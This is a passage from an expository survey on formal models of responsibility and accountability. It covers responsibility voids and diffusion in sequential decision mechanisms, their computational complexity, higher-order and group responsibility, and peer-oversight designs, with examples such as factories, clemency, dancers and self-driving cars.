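The model also simplifies by assuming that a single adversary controls all dishonest parties. In reality, one dishonest party, A, might wait for a secret signal from another, B, before attacking. Someone who sees only the attack cannot tell whether B was involved, so accountability would be impossible. The single-adversary assumption excludes this case, and Künnemann and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their results less general.

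Tamarin does not check whether a real judge could compute the verdict. A verdict function can refer to any event in the model, including the adversary's corruption of a party, which no judge would see. For Kroll's protocol, Künnemann and colleagues address this by writing the judge as a program that uses only the log, the taxpayer's claim and the outside source that indicates whether the result was correct. A real judge would still need access to such a source.

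Researchers rarely verify accountability, perhaps partly because doing so requires modelling evidence and a judge. Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, reviewed 53 papers published between January 2022 and April 2025 that used Tamarin or a similar tool, ProVerif. They counted 38 occurrences of authentication properties and 35 of confidentiality, but only seven of accountability. To make such checks easier, they provide a catalogue of security properties, including accountability, with example models that users can run and adapt.

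The most basic limitation is that the correct verdict depends on which runs the user treats as equivalent. In Morio and Künnemann's method, the same case tests determine which runs are equivalent and produce the verdict. Completeness then follows from the other conditions, so Tamarin does not test it separately. Under the first mixnet rule, for example, the verdict can omit a later server that also tampered with Alice's message, and the method does not count this as an error because no test matches that server. This problem resembles the objection to the policies of Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, which could already contain the judging procedure they were meant to test.

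In the hospital example, the verdict depends on how the user writes the tests. Suppose M can carry out only one request per run. One user writes separate tests for the two ways of submitting a request, and another writes a single test that blames the doctor in either case. Both versions meet all the conditions. When D and C collude, the first version gives the verdict {{D, C}} and the second gives {{D}}.

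## Can a design be checked in advance for responsibility voids?

A designer who finds a responsibility void before a procedure is in use can still remove it, for example by changing the order in which people decide. To find it, the designer has to check every possible course of events, as Tamarin does for security protocols. Jiang and Naumov determine how hard this is for a simple kind of design called a sequential decision-making mechanism. Agents 1 to n each act once, in that order, and each agent sees all earlier choices. Agent i acts by setting a group vᵢ of true-or-false variables, so two variables can encode up to four actions. The choices should satisfy a constraint, written as a Boolean formula γ.

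Responsibility is again counterfactual. Agent i is responsible for a violation of γ if, given the earlier choices, it had an action that would have guaranteed γ. A void is a violation with no responsible agent, and diffusion is a violation with at least two.

### Changing the order

Suppose an innocent prisoner on death row asks for clemency, which in many US states requires the support of both a board and the governor. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the prisoner lives, so every execution leaves a void. In practice the board decides first, as in Shi's example from Montana, and the governor is responsible for refusing after the board has supported the petition. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible, because the governor cannot overrule it and the board could not have guaranteed clemency by supporting the petition. Reversing the order swaps their roles, so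 neither order removes the void. The two factories with 20 kg each have the same structure.

Choosing in order works better in Jiang and Naumov's other example. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition whose rules require a woman and a man from each team to appear in the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose without coordinating, they may appear in three different colours, in which case the judges disqualify them.

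| Order of choosing | Responsible if the team is disqualified |
|---|---|
| all at once | nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

In the second row, both men know Ann's colour and could have matched it. In the last row, neither man can guarantee a match, but Ann can always copy one of them. The remaining orders just swap Bob and Charles, so the team avoids both voids and diffusion only if Ann chooses last.

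An action that guarantees γ when all agents act at once still guarantees it when they act one after another. Making agents act in sequence can therefore add responsible agents but never remove any, so it cannot create a void or remove existing diffusion.

The clemency void also depends on the definition of responsibility. Under Shi's other definition, a board that refuses clemency is responsible for seeing to the execution, because it could guarantee the execution from the start and its refusal removed the last chance of avoiding it. Shi proves that if both this and counterfactual responsibility count, games with two agents who take turns and see everything have no voids for any avoidable outcome. If the agent who removed the last chance of avoiding the outcome could guarantee it throughout, that agent is responsible for seeing to it. If at some point that agent could not guarantee it, the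 other agent could have prevented it at that point and is counterfactually responsible.

The proof fails with three agents. In 2014, Montana legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency without the board's support. In Shi's model, if the legislature rejects the bill and the board then denies the petition, nobody is responsible, in either sense, for the prisoner staying in prison. The board could not guarantee that outcome from the start, because the legislature might have passed the bill.

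### Why voids are harder to rule out than diffusion

Jiang and Naumov write cfᵢ for the statement that agent i has an action that guarantees γ, given the choices of the agents before it:

cfᵢ = ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

The quantifiers in cfᵢ range over alternative choices, so they leave the actual choices of agents i to n unchanged. A design is free of voids if this formula is true:

∀v₁ … ∀vₙ (¬γ → cf₁ ∨ … ∨ cfₙ)

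Each cfᵢ has the form ∃∀, so with the outer "for all" the whole formula has the form ∀∃∀ and is a Π₃ question. A design is free of diffusion if every violation of γ makes at most one of the statements cf₁, …, cfₙ true:

∀v₁ … ∀vₙ (¬γ → ¬(cfᵢ ∧ cfⱼ) for all i ≠ j)

Here the cfᵢ are negated, which turns ∃∀ into ∀∃. The new "for all" merges with the outer one, leaving a Π₂ question.

Someone looking for a flaw can show that a design allows diffusion by naming a violating combination of actions, two agents, and an action for each that would have been safe. To show that the design allows a void, they have to prove that every alternative action of every agent could have gone wrong.

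The standard Π₃-complete problem is to decide whether, for every setting of variables x, some setting of variables y makes a formula φ true for every setting of variables z. To show that checking for voids is at least this hard, Jiang and Naumov turn each instance of the problem into a mechanism with three agents. Agent 1 sets x, agent 2 sets y and an extra switch t, and agent 3 sets z. The constraint is γ = φ ∧ t.

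- If the answer is yes, agent 2 can always respond to x with a suitable y and turn t on, which guarantees γ. Agent 2 is therefore responsible for every violation, and there is no void.
- If the answer is no, there is a setting of x for which every y has a z that makes φ false. Suppose agent 1 chooses this x and agent 2 leaves t off, which violates γ. Agent 2 could not have guaranteed γ, because agent 3 could have made φ false. Agents 1 and 3 could not have guaranteed it either, because neither controls t. This is a void.

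An algorithm that detects voids could therefore solve every Π₃ problem.

**Hardness for diffusion.** The standard Π₂-complete problem is to decide whether every x has a y that makes φ true. Agent 1 sets x and a switch z₁, agent 2 sets y and a switch z₂, and the constraint is γ = (¬φ ∧ z₁) ∨ z₂. Agent 2 can always guarantee γ by turning on z₂, so there is diffusion only if agent 1 can guarantee it too.

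- If every x has a suitable y, agent 2 can always make φ true and leave z₂ off, which violates γ. Agent 1 therefore cannot guarantee γ, and there is no diffusion.
- If some x has no suitable y, agent 1 can guarantee γ by choosing this x and turning on z₁. If both agents leave their switches off, γ is false and both are responsible.

### Why ruling out both is easier

A designer would usually want exactly one responsible agent for every violation. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking this requirement is only Π₂-complete, even though it combines a Π₂ condition with a Π₃ condition.

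Their test goes through the agents in order and considers two cases at each agent's turn:

1. If the agent can guarantee γ, it is responsible for any violation that follows, so no later agent may be. This is the case only if each of the agent's actions settles whether γ will be true. If a later agent could still make a difference, then on some continuation one of them would have the last chance to satisfy γ and miss it, and would share the responsibility.
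2. If the agent cannot guarantee γ, it is not responsible for anything. The test then has to succeed after each of its possible actions.

If no agents are left, γ must be true.

In the first case, the later agents cannot change the result, so "the agent has an action that satisfies γ whatever happens later" means the same as "γ can still become true", which has one fewer level of quantifiers. Checking that the later choices are irrelevant requires only a "for all" statement, that every two continuations give γ the same value. In the second case, the algorithm has to confirm that the agent cannot guarantee γ, a condition of the form ∀∃. The whole test therefore stays within Π₂.

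A construction similar to the one for voids shows that this problem is also Π₂-hard. Agent 1 sets x, agent 2 sets y and a switch z, and the constraint is γ = φ ∧ z. Agent 1 can never guarantee γ, because agent 2 may leave z off. Every violation therefore has exactly one responsible agent if and only if agent 2 can always satisfy γ, which it can do exactly when every x has a y that makes φ true.

### Running the check

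These results apply to designs described by a formula. If the game tree is written out, an algorithm can mark the nodes from which each agent can guarantee γ, then look for a violating leaf with no marked node above it. This takes time proportional to the number of agents times the number of nodes, in line with Shi's bound for evaluating formulas.

A graph with a crash state is just as easy to check. For each agent, the algorithm computes the states from which that agent alone can avoid the crash. It then deletes all these states and checks whether a path remains from the start to the crash. In the warehouse, it deletes "crossing", "standoff" and "done". The path from the depot through the corridor to the crash remains, and this is the void described earlier.

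For a design described by a formula, one could give the void condition directly to a solver for quantified Boolean formulas. De Lima and Lorini's model checker for causes produces formulas of this kind. Jiang and Naumov report no experiments with such a solver. In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov (2026) lists efficient verification among the open questions.

Jiang and Naumov conclude that brute force and luck are not enough to design responsible mechanisms. But their hardness results concern the worst case, which requires agents with a huge number of actions. In the proof for voids, agent 2 has more than two billion actions if y contains 30 variables.

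If each agent has only a few actions, a void has a short proof. The proof consists of the violating choices and, for each action an agent could have taken instead, one continuation that also violates γ. For 40 factories that can each dump or hold back, the proof is one violating combination and 40 continuations. Deciding whether a void exists is then in NP, so an ordinary satisfiability solver could search for a void.

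### What void-free designs look like

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) compare historical procedures for passing laws. In colonial Maryland, Rhode Island and Connecticut, the assembly could reject a bill or send it to the English king, who could approve or veto it. Either could stop a bill, but neither could guarantee that it became law. Under the US Constitution, Congress (treated as one agent) can guarantee either outcome, because it can reject a bill or override the president's veto.

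Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator if it can guarantee each possible outcome from the start. In an elected dictatorship, every course of events reaches a point where some agent becomes a dictator, but earlier choices may determine which agent this is. In their hypothetical example, which has no dictator at the start, the assembly sends each bill either to the king, who decides, or to the governor, who chooses whether the assembly or the king decides. Either the king or the assembly therefore always becomes a dictator.

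Jiang and Naumov report a theorem from another 2025 paper by Naumov and Tao. If agents have perfect information, the designs without voids are exactly the elected dictatorships. Here, "without voids" means that somebody is responsible whether a bill passes or fails.

One direction is immediate, because a dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened. The other has a short proof if agents take turns and the only outcomes are "yes" and "no":

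1. Suppose some course of events never reaches a dictator. Follow it to the first point where any agent can guarantee an outcome. Let this agent be A and the outcome "no".
2. At that point, nobody can guarantee "yes". A cannot, because A is not a dictator, and no other agent can, because two agents cannot guarantee opposite outcomes.
3. Some next move leaves A able to guarantee "no" and nobody able to guarantee "yes". Otherwise, every move that preserves A's power would also let somebody guarantee "yes". This could only be A, who would then have had that power already.
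4. Repeating step 3 leads to a "no" that nobody could have prevented.

The colonial procedure is not an elected dictatorship, because if the assembly rejects a bill, no agent ever had the power to guarantee both outcomes. The theorem therefore implies that the procedure has a void, which occurs when the assembly rejects a bill. Nobody is responsible for the rejection, since neither the assembly nor the king could have guaranteed that the bill became law.

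### Do all void-free designs need a dictator?

Jiang and Naumov write that there are many non-trivial designs with neither voids nor diffusion. This does not contradict the theorem, because they count only violations of γ. Suppose the dancers choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles. Every disqualification has somebody responsible for it, so the design has no void in their sense, but it is not an elected dictatorship. If Bob matches Ann, the team qualifies and nobody could have guaranteed a disqualification, which Naumov and Tao would count as a void.

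The appropriate way to count outcomes depends on whether people agree about which ones are undesirable. Everyone on the team wants to avoid disqualification, but people disagree about whether a bill should pass, and Naumov suggests counting all outcomes when there is such disagreement. This choice can reverse the result of a check. The colonial procedure has no void if only passing a bad law counts as undesirable, because the assembly and the king could each have stopped the law. If only rejecting a good law counts, the procedure has the same void as the clemency procedure.

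If a violation is possible, a design with neither voids nor diffusion is an elected dictatorship, even if only violations count. This follows from Jiang and Naumov's test. On every course of events there is a first agent who can guarantee γ, and that agent's action settles the result. If all of that agent's actions satisfied γ, the agent before it could have guaranteed γ by making the choice that led there, so the later agent would not be the first. The first agent must therefore be able to satisfy γ or violate it, which makes that agent a dictator at that point. When Ann chooses last, for example, she can match one of the men or, with three colours available, avoid matching either.

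Such designs can still be complicated, because who decides may depend on the earlier choices in intricate ways. The Π₂-completeness result means that even recognising such a design from its formula is hard in general.

Naumov and Tao prove a related theorem about diffusion for designs in which agents take turns and see everything, and all outcomes count. Any such design without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents it must have a dictator from the start. The main idea is that no agent may be able to end the procedure early. Suppose the president can sign a bill, which ends the procedure, or veto it, which leaves the final decision to Congress. If the president vetoes the bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because each could have made it law.

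The full proof first reduces a design to the smallest one in which every agent keeps the same powers. It then shows that, without diffusion, whoever makes the final choice in the reduced design can choose any outcome.

Under these conditions, a design without diffusion also has no voids, since every elected dictatorship is free of voids. This no longer follows if only violations count. For example, when the board decides first, the clemency procedure has no diffusion of responsibility for an execution but does have a void.

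### Votes on several criteria

Research on voids in committees often starts from the discursive dilemma. Suppose three engineers vote on whether a robot has been tested and whether it has been documented, and the company releases it if each question gets a majority of "yes" votes.

| Engineer | Tested? | Documented? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | release |
| 2 | yes | no | do not release |
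| 3 | no | yes | do not release |
| Majority | yes | yes | do not release |

The company releases the robot although two of the three engineers think it should not. None of the three is counterfactually responsible, because no single engineer can guarantee a majority for "no" on either question. Under the causal test, which keeps the other votes fixed, each engineer could have stopped the release by changing a "yes" to a "no", but that would have meant voting against their own judgement on that question. Whether there is a void therefore depends on whether an untruthful vote counts as an available option.

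Philip Pettit and others have argued that this kind of procedure is vulnerable to voids. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees replied in 2011 that it is not vulnerable if members may vote untruthfully. Duijf and Van De Putte take up this debate in *The problem of no hands* (2021), and Jiang and Naumov credit them with characterising the void-free procedures in this setting.

A committee can also divide responsibility by subject. In an example from Naumov, a professor wants to hire a researcher in AI ethics. An assistant removes every applicant with a background in ethics from the shortlist, and the professor then picks someone without a background in AI. The assistant is responsible for the new hire's lack of a background in ethics, and the professor for the lack of one in AI. Braham and van Hees (2018) call this fragmentation in *Voids or Fragmentation*. According to Jiang and Naumov, that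 paper proves that, in the setting of the discursive dilemma, every non-dictatorial procedure has voids, fragmentation or both.

### Hiding information

A designer can also control responsibility by limiting what agents know. In an example from Naumov, three self-driving cars approach a junction, and each can slow down or keep its speed. They collide only if all three do the same. If they choose in the order A, B, C and see all earlier choices, B and C are both responsible for any collision, since each could have prevented it by choosing differently from the cars before it. If the design hides A's choice from B, B can no longer guarantee safety, and C alone is responsible.

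This design has neither voids nor diffusion of responsibility for collisions, but when A and B choose differently, a collision is impossible, so nobody is a dictator. The argument that such designs must be elected dictatorships depends on every agent seeing all earlier choices. The drawback is that A and B are never responsible for anything. Naumov suggests that some designs should instead make each agent responsible in at least one outcome, so that everyone has a stake.

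Hidden information can also create a void in a design, even when one agent has an action for each outcome at the last step. In 2017, two candidates for Northumberland County Council in England drew straws after a tied vote. In Naumov's model, one candidate holds a long and a short straw with only the ends showing, and the other wins by pulling the long one. The candidate who pulls has a winning action and a losing action but does not know which is which. Naumov holds an agent responsible only if the agent knew which action would have prevented the outcome, so nobody is responsible for the result.

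The theorem about elected dictatorships becomes weaker when agents have imperfect information. Jiang and Naumov report that two variants then bound the class of void-free designs. Every epistemic elected dictatorship is void-free, and every void-free design is a semi-epistemic elected dictatorship, but neither converse holds.

### Moving control from one agent to another

The last design tool Naumov discusses is to change who controls which decision. His example is a simplified model of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The proposed redesign differs from the original only in who controls the handover:

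| State | Possible next states | Control in the original | Control in the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| autopilot drives | handover, crash | autopilot | autopilot |
| handover | autopilot drives, human drives | autopilot | human |
| human drives | human drives, crash | human | human |

In the original design, if the autopilot hands over and the human then crashes, both are counterfactually responsible, because the autopilot could have kept driving safely and the human could have driven safely. In the redesign, the autopilot can no longer guarantee safety, because the human may take over and crash, so only the human is responsible for such a crash.

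For the other crashes, the deletion check described above finds a responsibility void that the original design did not have. In the redesign, the human can guarantee safety from "handover" and "human drives", and the autopilot cannot guarantee it from any state. Deleting the human's two states leaves a direct path from "autopilot drives" to "crash", so nobody is counterfactually responsible if the autopilot crashes before the first handover point.

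Naumov avoids this void by also counting responsibility for seeing to an outcome. The autopilot is then responsible because its last action made the crash unavoidable. But under this wider definition, diffusion returns if the autopilot crashes after passing a handover point, because the autopilot saw to the crash and the human could have prevented it by taking over earlier and driving safely. The redesign therefore removes diffusion for crashes at the end of the human's driving, but not for all crashes.

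## Can higher-order or group responsibility fill the voids, and what does checking that cost?

A designer cannot always remove a responsibility void, and sometimes nobody notices the void until after an accident. Researchers have proposed two ways to still find somebody responsible. One is higher-order responsibility, which falls on an individual who could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for any harm. The other is group responsibility, which falls on agents who could have prevented the harm together.

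### Responsibility for a void

In the warehouse, no single agent is responsible for a crash in the corridor, but both robots would have been responsible for a crash at the crossing. The dispatcher could therefore have ruled out a void by choosing the crossing, which makes the dispatcher second-order responsible for the crash in the corridor.

Shi introduced this idea for game trees, and Jiang and Naumov study it for mechanisms in which each agent acts once and sees all earlier choices. In their main example, factories A, B and C each hold 20 kg of pollutant and decide in that order whether to release it, and any one load is enough to kill the fish.

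| What happened | Responsible individual | Order | Responsible group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B hold back, C dumps | C | first | {C} |
| A holds back, B dumps, C does either | B | second | {B, C} |
| A dumps, B and C do either | A | third | {A, B, C} |

If only C dumps, C is responsible, because C could have saved the fish by holding back. If B dumps after A has held back, nobody could have guaranteed that the fish survived, since B could not control C. But if B had held back, C would have been responsible for any deaths, so B is second-order responsible for the void. If A dumps, B and C can no longer save the fish. A could not have ruled out a void, because B might have dumped next. But A could have ensured that somebody was responsible at the first or second order by holding back, so A is third-order responsible.

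Let γ again be the constraint that the agents should satisfy, and let Gₖ be the void of order k, with G₀ = ¬γ. The general definition is:

Rₖ(i) = Gₖ₋₁ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ ¬Gₖ₋₁

Gₖ = Gₖ₋₁ ∧ ¬Rₖ(1) ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₖ(n)

Agent i is responsible at order k if the void of order k − 1 occurred and i had an action that would have ruled it out. The void of order k contains the cases where no agent had such an action. In the example, G₀ contains seven combinations of choices, G₁ contains six, G₂ contains four, and G₃ is empty.

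Some designs need fewer orders of responsibility. If A holds 20 kg and B and C hold 10 kg each, the only first-order void occurs when A dumps. A could have avoided that void by holding back, so G₂ is already empty.

### How many orders are enough?

Jiang and Naumov prove that in a mechanism with n agents, the void of order n is always empty, provided that some combination of choices satisfies γ. The proof fixes one such combination and works backwards from the last agent:

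1. If everyone before the last agent follows the combination, the last agent can satisfy γ and is responsible for any violation.
2. If everyone before agent n − 1 follows it, agent n − 1 can follow it too. Any later violation would then have somebody responsible at the first order. So after any violation, either somebody is responsible at the first order or agent n − 1 is responsible at the second.
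3. Each further step back adds at most one order, so the argument reaches the start after n steps.

The three factories show that n orders can be necessary.

Shi earlier proved a weaker bound for game trees, where an agent may act several times. As long as a void contains some outcomes but not all, some agent has a move that rules it out and another that leaves it possible. If an outcome in the void then occurs, that agent is responsible for it, so each order removes at least one outcome from the void. A tree with N outcomes therefore has no void of order N − 1. For 40 factories, this bound is over a trillion, while Jiang and Naumov's is 40.

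Jiang and Naumov attribute the improvement to their agents acting only once. But their argument also works on Shi's trees if applied along a path to an outcome without the harm. The number of orders is then at most the number of moves on the shortest such path, however often each agent acts.

The theorem requires agents to act one after another. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) describe the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles, in which the president authorises a launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. Suppose the country is under attack and no launch follows. Neither the president nor either officer could have guaranteed a launch, so there is a void. Nobody could have ruled out this void either, because one of the officers might still have failed to turn a key, so the void remains at every order.

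### Two more alternations for each order

Jiang and Naumov prove that, for any fixed k, deciding whether the void of order k is empty is Π₂ₖ₊₁-complete when a formula describes the mechanism. For k = 1, this is the Π₃ result for ordinary voids.

Each order adds two quantifier alternations because the definition applies the ∃∀ test to a statement that already contains that test. First-order responsibility has the form ∃∀. An agent is second-order responsible if it has an action (∃) such that, whatever happens later (∀), γ holds or somebody is first-order responsible (∃∀), which gives ∃∀∃∀. The designer asks whether somebody is responsible after every possible violation. This puts another ∀ in front, so the second-order check is in Π₅ and the third-order check is in Π₇.

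The hardness proof starts with a quantified statement ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … ∀x₂ₖ₊₁ φ and builds a mechanism with 2k + 1 agents. Agent i sets xᵢ, and each even-numbered agent also has a switch. The constraint γ requires φ to be true and all k switches to be on.

- If the statement is true, the even agents can always satisfy γ by responding to the odd ones. The backward argument above then needs to count only the k even agents, so the void of order k is empty.
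- If the statement is false, the odd agents have a strategy that makes φ false whatever the even agents do. Suppose they follow it and all the switches are off. There are now k + 1 separate reasons why γ fails, and a single agent can remove only one of them. Each order of responsibility makes up for one reason, so nobody is responsible at order k or below.

The printed proof of the second case has a repairable flaw, because it changes one agent's action but keeps all later actions fixed. An even agent could then remove two reasons at once, by turning on its switch and by changing its variables so that the odd agents' later moves no longer fit their strategy. The argument works if the later odd agents instead adapt their moves to keep following the strategy.

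If the game tree is written out, the check is easy for every order. The formula for Gₖ contains (2n + 1)ᵏ copies of ¬γ, but an algorithm can compute each void once and reuse it, making one pass over the tree per agent and order.

### Blaming a group

The last column of the factory table lists the minimal coalitions that could have prevented the deaths. Baier and colleagues call these coalitions strategically backward responsible. Under their definitions, voids remain only in two exceptional cases: the outcome cannot occur, or even all the agents together cannot guarantee avoiding it. In a game without chance, the second case means that the outcome is inevitable.

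The exception is more common when outcomes depend on chance. At the icy junction, brakes can fail, so the two drivers together cannot guarantee safety even if both brake. If both drive on and crash, no group is forward or strategically responsible. Mu and Najib's degrees of responsibility still apply, because they compare probabilities.

Baier and colleagues describe the earlier bodyguard and assassin case as a void. Neither alone is causally responsible for the man's survival, but under the paper's own definition the pair is, because together they could have killed him by using the poison without the antidote.

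Group responsibility spreads blame widely. Suppose a candidate loses a secret ballot by four votes to seven. Any six voters could have ensured that the candidate won, so all 462 groups of six are strategically responsible for the defeat. Even the four people who voted for the candidate belong to such groups. The causal test, which keeps the other votes fixed, narrows this to the 21 pairs among the seven who voted against. If factory A dumps and factories B and C do not, B and C still belong to the strategically responsible group. Jiang and Naumov warn that sharing responsibility in a group can create a "circle of blame".

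Finding out whether an individual belongs to a responsible group can also take a lot of computation, even when the game tree is written out, because there can be so many groups.

The construction with switches shows that checking even one named coalition is hard if a formula describes the mechanism. The even agents can jointly guarantee γ exactly when the quantified statement is true, and no smaller coalition can, because an agent left out might leave its switch off. So the even agents are forward responsible for violations of γ exactly when the statement is true. Deciding whether they are responsible is PSPACE-complete when the number of alternations is unlimited.

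| Question about a mechanism described by a formula | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does every violation leave somebody responsible at the first order? | Π₃-complete |
| The same, at order k or below, for fixed k | Π₂ₖ₊₁-complete |
| The same, at any order | NP-complete |
| Does every violation leave some group responsible? | NP-complete |
| Is this named group forward responsible? | PSPACE-complete |

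Both NP-complete questions are equivalent to asking whether γ is satisfiable. If it is, the emptiness theorem guarantees that some individual is responsible at some order, and all the agents together could have chosen a combination that satisfies γ. In these mechanisms, higher-order and group responsibility therefore each fill every void exactly when the harm was avoidable. A designer who accepts any order or any group learns only whether the harm was avoidable. To learn more, the designer has to ask which order or how large a group the design requires.

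### Turning a group into an agent

Holding a group responsible assumes that its members could have coordinated. A designer can ensure this by putting the members' decisions under common control. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives an example with three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste into lake 1 or 2, factory 2 into lake 2 or 3, and factory 3 into lake 1 or 3. The factories choose in that order, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish.

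If factory 1 uses lake 1 and factory 2 uses lake 3, factory 3 cannot avoid killing fish, and no individual factory is responsible. Factory 2 is second-order responsible because it could have used lake 2 and left the outcome to factory 3. The responsible group is factories 2 and 3. If one company runs both, it can always save the fish and is individually responsible whenever they die. If one company runs factories 1 and 2 instead, a void remains.

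Giving one agent control of everything removes every void if the harm is avoidable, but then nobody can correct that agent's mistakes. Mohsen and Naumov therefore look for ways to distribute control so that at least k agents are responsible for every harm. They propose this as a design principle for systems of AI agents that oversee one another.

The algorithm gives each state a value, the number of wrong moves that separate it from inevitable harm. The value is 0 if harm is already inevitable, 1 if a single wrong move can make it inevitable, and so on. A suitable distribution exists exactly when every starting state has a value of at least k. In that case k agents are enough, with agent j controlling the states of value j. The test takes polynomial time in the size of the graph. In the lake example, one wrong move by factory 2 can make harm inevitable, so no distribution makes two agents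 responsible for every harm.

The algorithm assigns states rather than machines to agents, so different agents may control the same factory in different situations. An engineer would still have to check whether that is practical.

### What the verdicts mean

Jiang and Naumov call factory A "second-order responsible for the death of the fish" in the two-factory case, but they also explain second-order responsibility as responsibility for the void, the fact that nobody is accountable. The formula supports only the second description, since it tests whether the agent could have avoided the void, not the harm. Shi also describes second-order responsibility as responsibility for the void, and she often traces such voids to the managers who divided up the work or to the authorities that made the rules.

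An agent can therefore avoid second-order responsibility by making harm more likely. Suppose a manager can choose between two procedures. The first fails once in a thousand times and leaves a void when it does. The second fails once in ten times, and a single worker is always responsible for the failure. The manager is second-order responsible for a failure only if they chose the first procedure, even though it is safer.

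Some evidence suggests that people blame agents for their power over others. In three experiments reported in *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026), participants assigned more responsibility to group members who could influence others, especially if those members knew about their potential impact. The experiments do not test higher-order responsibility directly, because influencing what others do is different from determining whether they will be accountable.

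Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility because it promotes individual accountability. In their example, only B is second-order responsible, while group responsibility falls on B and C together. But higher orders can also produce diffusion. In Shi's model of the Montana clemency case, the legislature rejects the bill and the board then denies the petition, which leaves a void. Either could have avoided the void by leaving the final decision to the governor, so both are responsible for it.

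Jiang and Naumov cite the philosopher Christian List, and Mehdi Dastani and Vahid Yazdanpanah, among others, for the alternative view that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Such a verdict gives useful guidance if only one joint plan would have worked. For factories B and C, that plan is for both to hold back, so if only B dumps, B is the one that departed from it. In the warehouse corridor, two plans would have worked, because the robots could both have swerved left or both swerved right. After a crash, each robot has followed its part of one plan, so the group verdict does not show which robot should have acted differently, though it does give their designers a reason to agree on a side in advance.

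Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte keep responsibility individual but weaken the test for it. An agent is responsible if it did not take the most effective action to prevent the harm, even if no action could have guaranteed preventing it. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with three people who all vote by secret ballot to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, but each is responsible for not voting to spare it. Mohsen and Naumov note that this test makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time, a setting in which higher-order responsibility can also fail.

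The weaker test cannot fill every void of this kind. If two robots meet in the corridor with no dispatcher, neither side is a better choice, so both robots have done their best. Neither robot is responsible at any order, and only the two together could have prevented the crash.
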